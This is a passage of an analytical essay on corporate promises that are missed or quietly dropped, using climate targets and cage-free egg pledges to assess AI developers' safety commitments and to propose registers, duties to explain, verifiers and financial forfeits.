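The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed". The press covered three of the misses, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. All three companies had already admitted the failure in their reports.

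Jiang and colleagues then compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them. They found no significant difference in share prices, environmental proposals from shareholders or the tone of press coverage. Environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, except that one agency marked down companies that had missed unambitious targets. Yet press tone and environmental ratings had both improved significantly when companies announced their 2020 targets.

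FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. Newspaper headlines reported their failures, their shares fell by about 4 and 6 percent relative to the market in the days around the articles, and shareholders submitted environmental proposals at both companies the next year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that outsiders may punish a company more for admitting that it missed a target than for missing it. Anthropic took a similar risk when it disclosed that it had fallen short of its own testing rules.

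### Cage-free eggs due by 2025

Food companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens have been watched more closely than corporate climate targets, because advocacy groups track them company by company. More than 2,700 companies have made such a pledge, most with a 2025 deadline, according to *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025).

Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* reports that companies had fulfilled 48 percent of 415 commitments due in 2025, according to EggTrack, a tracker run by the charity Compassion in World Farming. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 percent of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier on a second tracker, Chicken Watch. That count includes older pledges, and companies had fulfilled 93 percent of those due in 2024.

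The drop from 2024 to 2025 may reflect how companies chose their deadlines. The most popular deadline by far was 2025, and Faunalytics notes that many companies set deadlines under pressure from campaigners or copied a common date, without working out how long the change would take.

Companies also abandoned or delayed egg pledges. Of the 852 commitments in EggTrack, they had withdrawn 50 and postponed 61, publishing a revised timeline for only 21 of those postponed. Another 29 companies kept the pledge but removed the deadline. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among the manufacturers that removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed the deadline.

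The pledges still achieved a good deal. Companies in EggTrack had switched an average of 85 percent of their eggs to cage-free, so many that missed the deadline had made most of the switch. Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries that linked each additional pledge to a small rise in cage-free housing, after accounting for new laws.

### Early credit, departing staff and loose wording

A promise is news when a company makes it, and raters can immediately record that a target exists. The outcome isn't known for years, and by then few people are interested. Among the companies Jiang and colleagues studied, 89 received press coverage for announcing a target and 51 for its outcome. Companies that set targets later also tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had noticed that missing a target had no consequences. OpenAI similarly received credit for its computing pledge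 four years before it was due to end.

Investors do not fit this explanation. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards, more so for more credible targets. Companies got credit from the press and the rating agencies instead. AI developers may be more interested in impressing recruits and governments, whose reactions are harder to measure.

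The people who make a promise may also leave before it falls due. Their successors have to carry it out without having received the credit for making it, and may not know what its wording was supposed to mean. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores that went cage-free took more than six years on average, which is long enough for many executives to change jobs. At OpenAI, Sutskever and Leike both left within a year of announcing the computing pledge. But the climate study did not examine staff turnover, and a promise can lapse even if the people who made it stay. Dario Amodei was Anthropic's chief executive both when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise.

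Loose wording lets a company under pressure choose the reading that is easiest to meet. Even a cage-free egg pledge can leave open which countries it covers. The InterContinental hotel group, IHG, reported that 99.2 percent of its American hotels were in line with its pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about ten multinationals. All ten had promised to go cage-free worldwide, so IHG had clearly missed its target. If its pledge had said only "our hotels", IHG could have argued that it meant the American ones. OpenAI's computing pledge left far more room for interpretation.

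The 320 companies whose climate targets disappeared had stated a percentage and a year. Precise wording makes a missed target easier to prove, but only if someone still remembers the promise.

### Costs that arrive after the credit

A company usually gets credit for making a promise long before it has to keep it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, analyses this kind of problem. It calls a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one example, a government that wants to keep people from settling on a flood plain says it will not build flood defences there. People build houses anyway because they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them.

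Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary AI developer, could gain $30 million in goodwill and easier recruitment by promising to delay a risky model, and that the delay would cost $20 million. Making and keeping the promise would leave it $10 million better off. But by the due date Larkmoor already has the $30 million, so it compares the $20 million cost of the delay with just the cost of breaking its promise. If the damage to its reputation would cost $5 million, it releases the model.

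People who foresaw this would not believe the promise, and Larkmoor would get no credit for making it, so the company would benefit from a way to bind itself. The problem gets worse if the cost of delay rises. If the model's expected sales triple before the due date, the delay might cost $60 million, and Larkmoor would not wait even to protect a reputation worth $50 million.

Anthropic's promise to pause partly fits this account, because a pause would have cost the company far more in 2026 than in 2023. But Karnofsky gave other reasons for the rewrite. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the public also foresees that the government will change its mind, whereas the climate raters apparently either did not foresee that companies would miss their targets or did not care.

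A company can also exaggerate how much its costs have risen. Target blamed the price of cage-free eggs for missing its pledge. At one of its Chicago stores, a dozen cost $1.70 more than a dozen caged eggs, but Bollard and Buckland found that they cost only 19 cents more to produce. In Michigan, where the law bans the sale of caged eggs, Target was selling cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as caged eggs in Chicago.

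### Rivals and missing scorekeepers

The Michigan price also shows the effect of making competitors match a promise. A supermarket that gives up caged eggs alone may lose customers who want the cheapest dozen, but under a statewide ban those customers can't buy caged eggs elsewhere in the state. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals addresses the same problem.

Companies can keep promises that their competitors don't match if doing so costs little. Amazon and Costco switched to cage-free eggs although Walmart and Kroger did not. An AI developer that paused development for a year while its rivals continued could lose much more than a grocer loses on eggs, so the comparison probably understates the pressure on AI companies to break their promises.

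Few people are paid to check whether companies met their old targets. Finding a target that disappeared means comparing years of reports, and the only news may be that a company did nothing. In the climate study, the press covered a missed target only when the company had admitted missing it. The AI industry relies on a few people to track its commitments, and one tracker, AI Lab Watch, fell out of date because it was the work of one person.

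Paid staff did track cage-free egg pledges, yet companies still missed about half of those due in 2025, by EggTrack's count. Tracking exposed the missed pledges but could not make companies keep them.

### A register and a duty to explain

A public register would list every promise with its due date and keep the entry open until someone recorded the outcome. CDP's records partly do this, since Jiang and colleagues could identify the 320 disappeared targets only because companies had once reported them there. But CDP let a company stop reporting on a target without explanation. A better register would flag the missing update and prevent the company from deleting the entry.

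There is some evidence that press attention helps. Companies whose emissions received more coverage met their targets more often and dropped fewer of them, although they may have differed in other ways too. Jiang and colleagues propose fixed dates for announcing outcomes, like those for earnings reports, so that journalists know when to look. For AI, one person could probably maintain a register of commitments by the dozen or so developers with safety frameworks, but the job would need funding that continues after that person leaves.

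A duty to explain changes would make it harder to drop a promise quietly. In 2021, the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages for farm animals, but it missed its 2023 deadline. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission failed to meet its obligation by not updating the timeline, according to the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026). A court can enforce a duty to explain a delay, but this ruling came about three years after the missed deadline and concerned a public body.

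General reporting laws may not be enough. In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 34 percent of the companies in the climate study had let their targets disappear, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that greater pressure may have led companies to drop targets quietly rather than miss them publicly. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have reported success less reliably. Either way, the duty should apply specifically to dropped and altered promises, including those outside the safety frameworks that SB 53 covers.

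### A named judge and money at stake

Naming a judge in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards what its promise meant. The Science Based Targets initiative partly fills this role for climate targets, and had approved those of 1,859 companies by the end of 2022. But it approves targets based on how ambitious they are at the start, so someone still has to judge whether companies meet them.

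The Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge about chickens raised for meat, requires outside verification, but companies had fulfilled only 6 percent of the pledges due by 2025, and 76 percent had not publicly reported their progress. The pledge also requires slower-growing breeds, which are expensive, so its low success rate is weak evidence about whether verification works. It does show that an outside verifier is of little use if the company submits nothing. Larkmoor's security pledge addresses this by counting a missing report as a failure.

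A company could also agree to forfeit money if it breaks a promise. In the $20 million example, Larkmoor would lose $5 million in reputation by breaking its promise, so a forfeit of more than $15 million would make it cheaper to keep it. If the delay cost $60 million, the forfeit would have to exceed $55 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be too small to make a difference in either case.

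Some companies already issue bonds whose interest rate rises if they miss a climate target. The Italian energy company Enel missed its emissions target for 2023 and had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on bonds tied to it, or €2.5 million a year for every €1 billion borrowed. The prospect of this penalty did not prevent the miss. Linking pay to targets may work better because it affects the people who make the decisions. In their study of announcements, Jiang and colleagues identify pay tied to environmental and social goals as one reason companies set targets and follow through despite falling share prices.

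The best experimental evidence on forfeits comes from individuals. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than others to pass a surprise test after a year. But only 11 percent of those offered the account signed up, and companies may be just as reluctant. A neutral party would also need the power to waive a company's forfeit if a rule proved harmful.

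### How climate targets differ from AI promises

Companies measure their emissions in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent under shared rules, so researchers could calculate whether a company would have met a climate target it no longer mentioned. Nobody could do this for most abandoned AI promises. After Google DeepMind removed the "2x" example from its threshold for AI research, outsiders had no standard measure for checking its newer models against the old wording. Even METR, with internal data, could give only a wide range for the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's 2023 pledge is an exception because it concerned computing power, which a company can count.

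Partial success is also worth more for climate targets than for AI safeguards. A company that achieves nine tenths of a promised emissions cut provides roughly nine tenths of the benefit, and one that finishes a year late still reduces emissions from then on. A safeguard against biological weapons that arrives a year after the model it was meant to protect may be too late to prevent an attack. A success rate of about 61 percent, as in the climate study, would therefore be much more worrying for AI safeguards.

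The 2020 targets also had the same final year, so researchers could examine a thousand outcomes together. Many AI promises are conditional, so they have no common deadline. But the leading AI developers are few and famous, and reporters follow them closely. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, had to search the records of more than a thousand companies, most of which received no press coverage when their targets expired.
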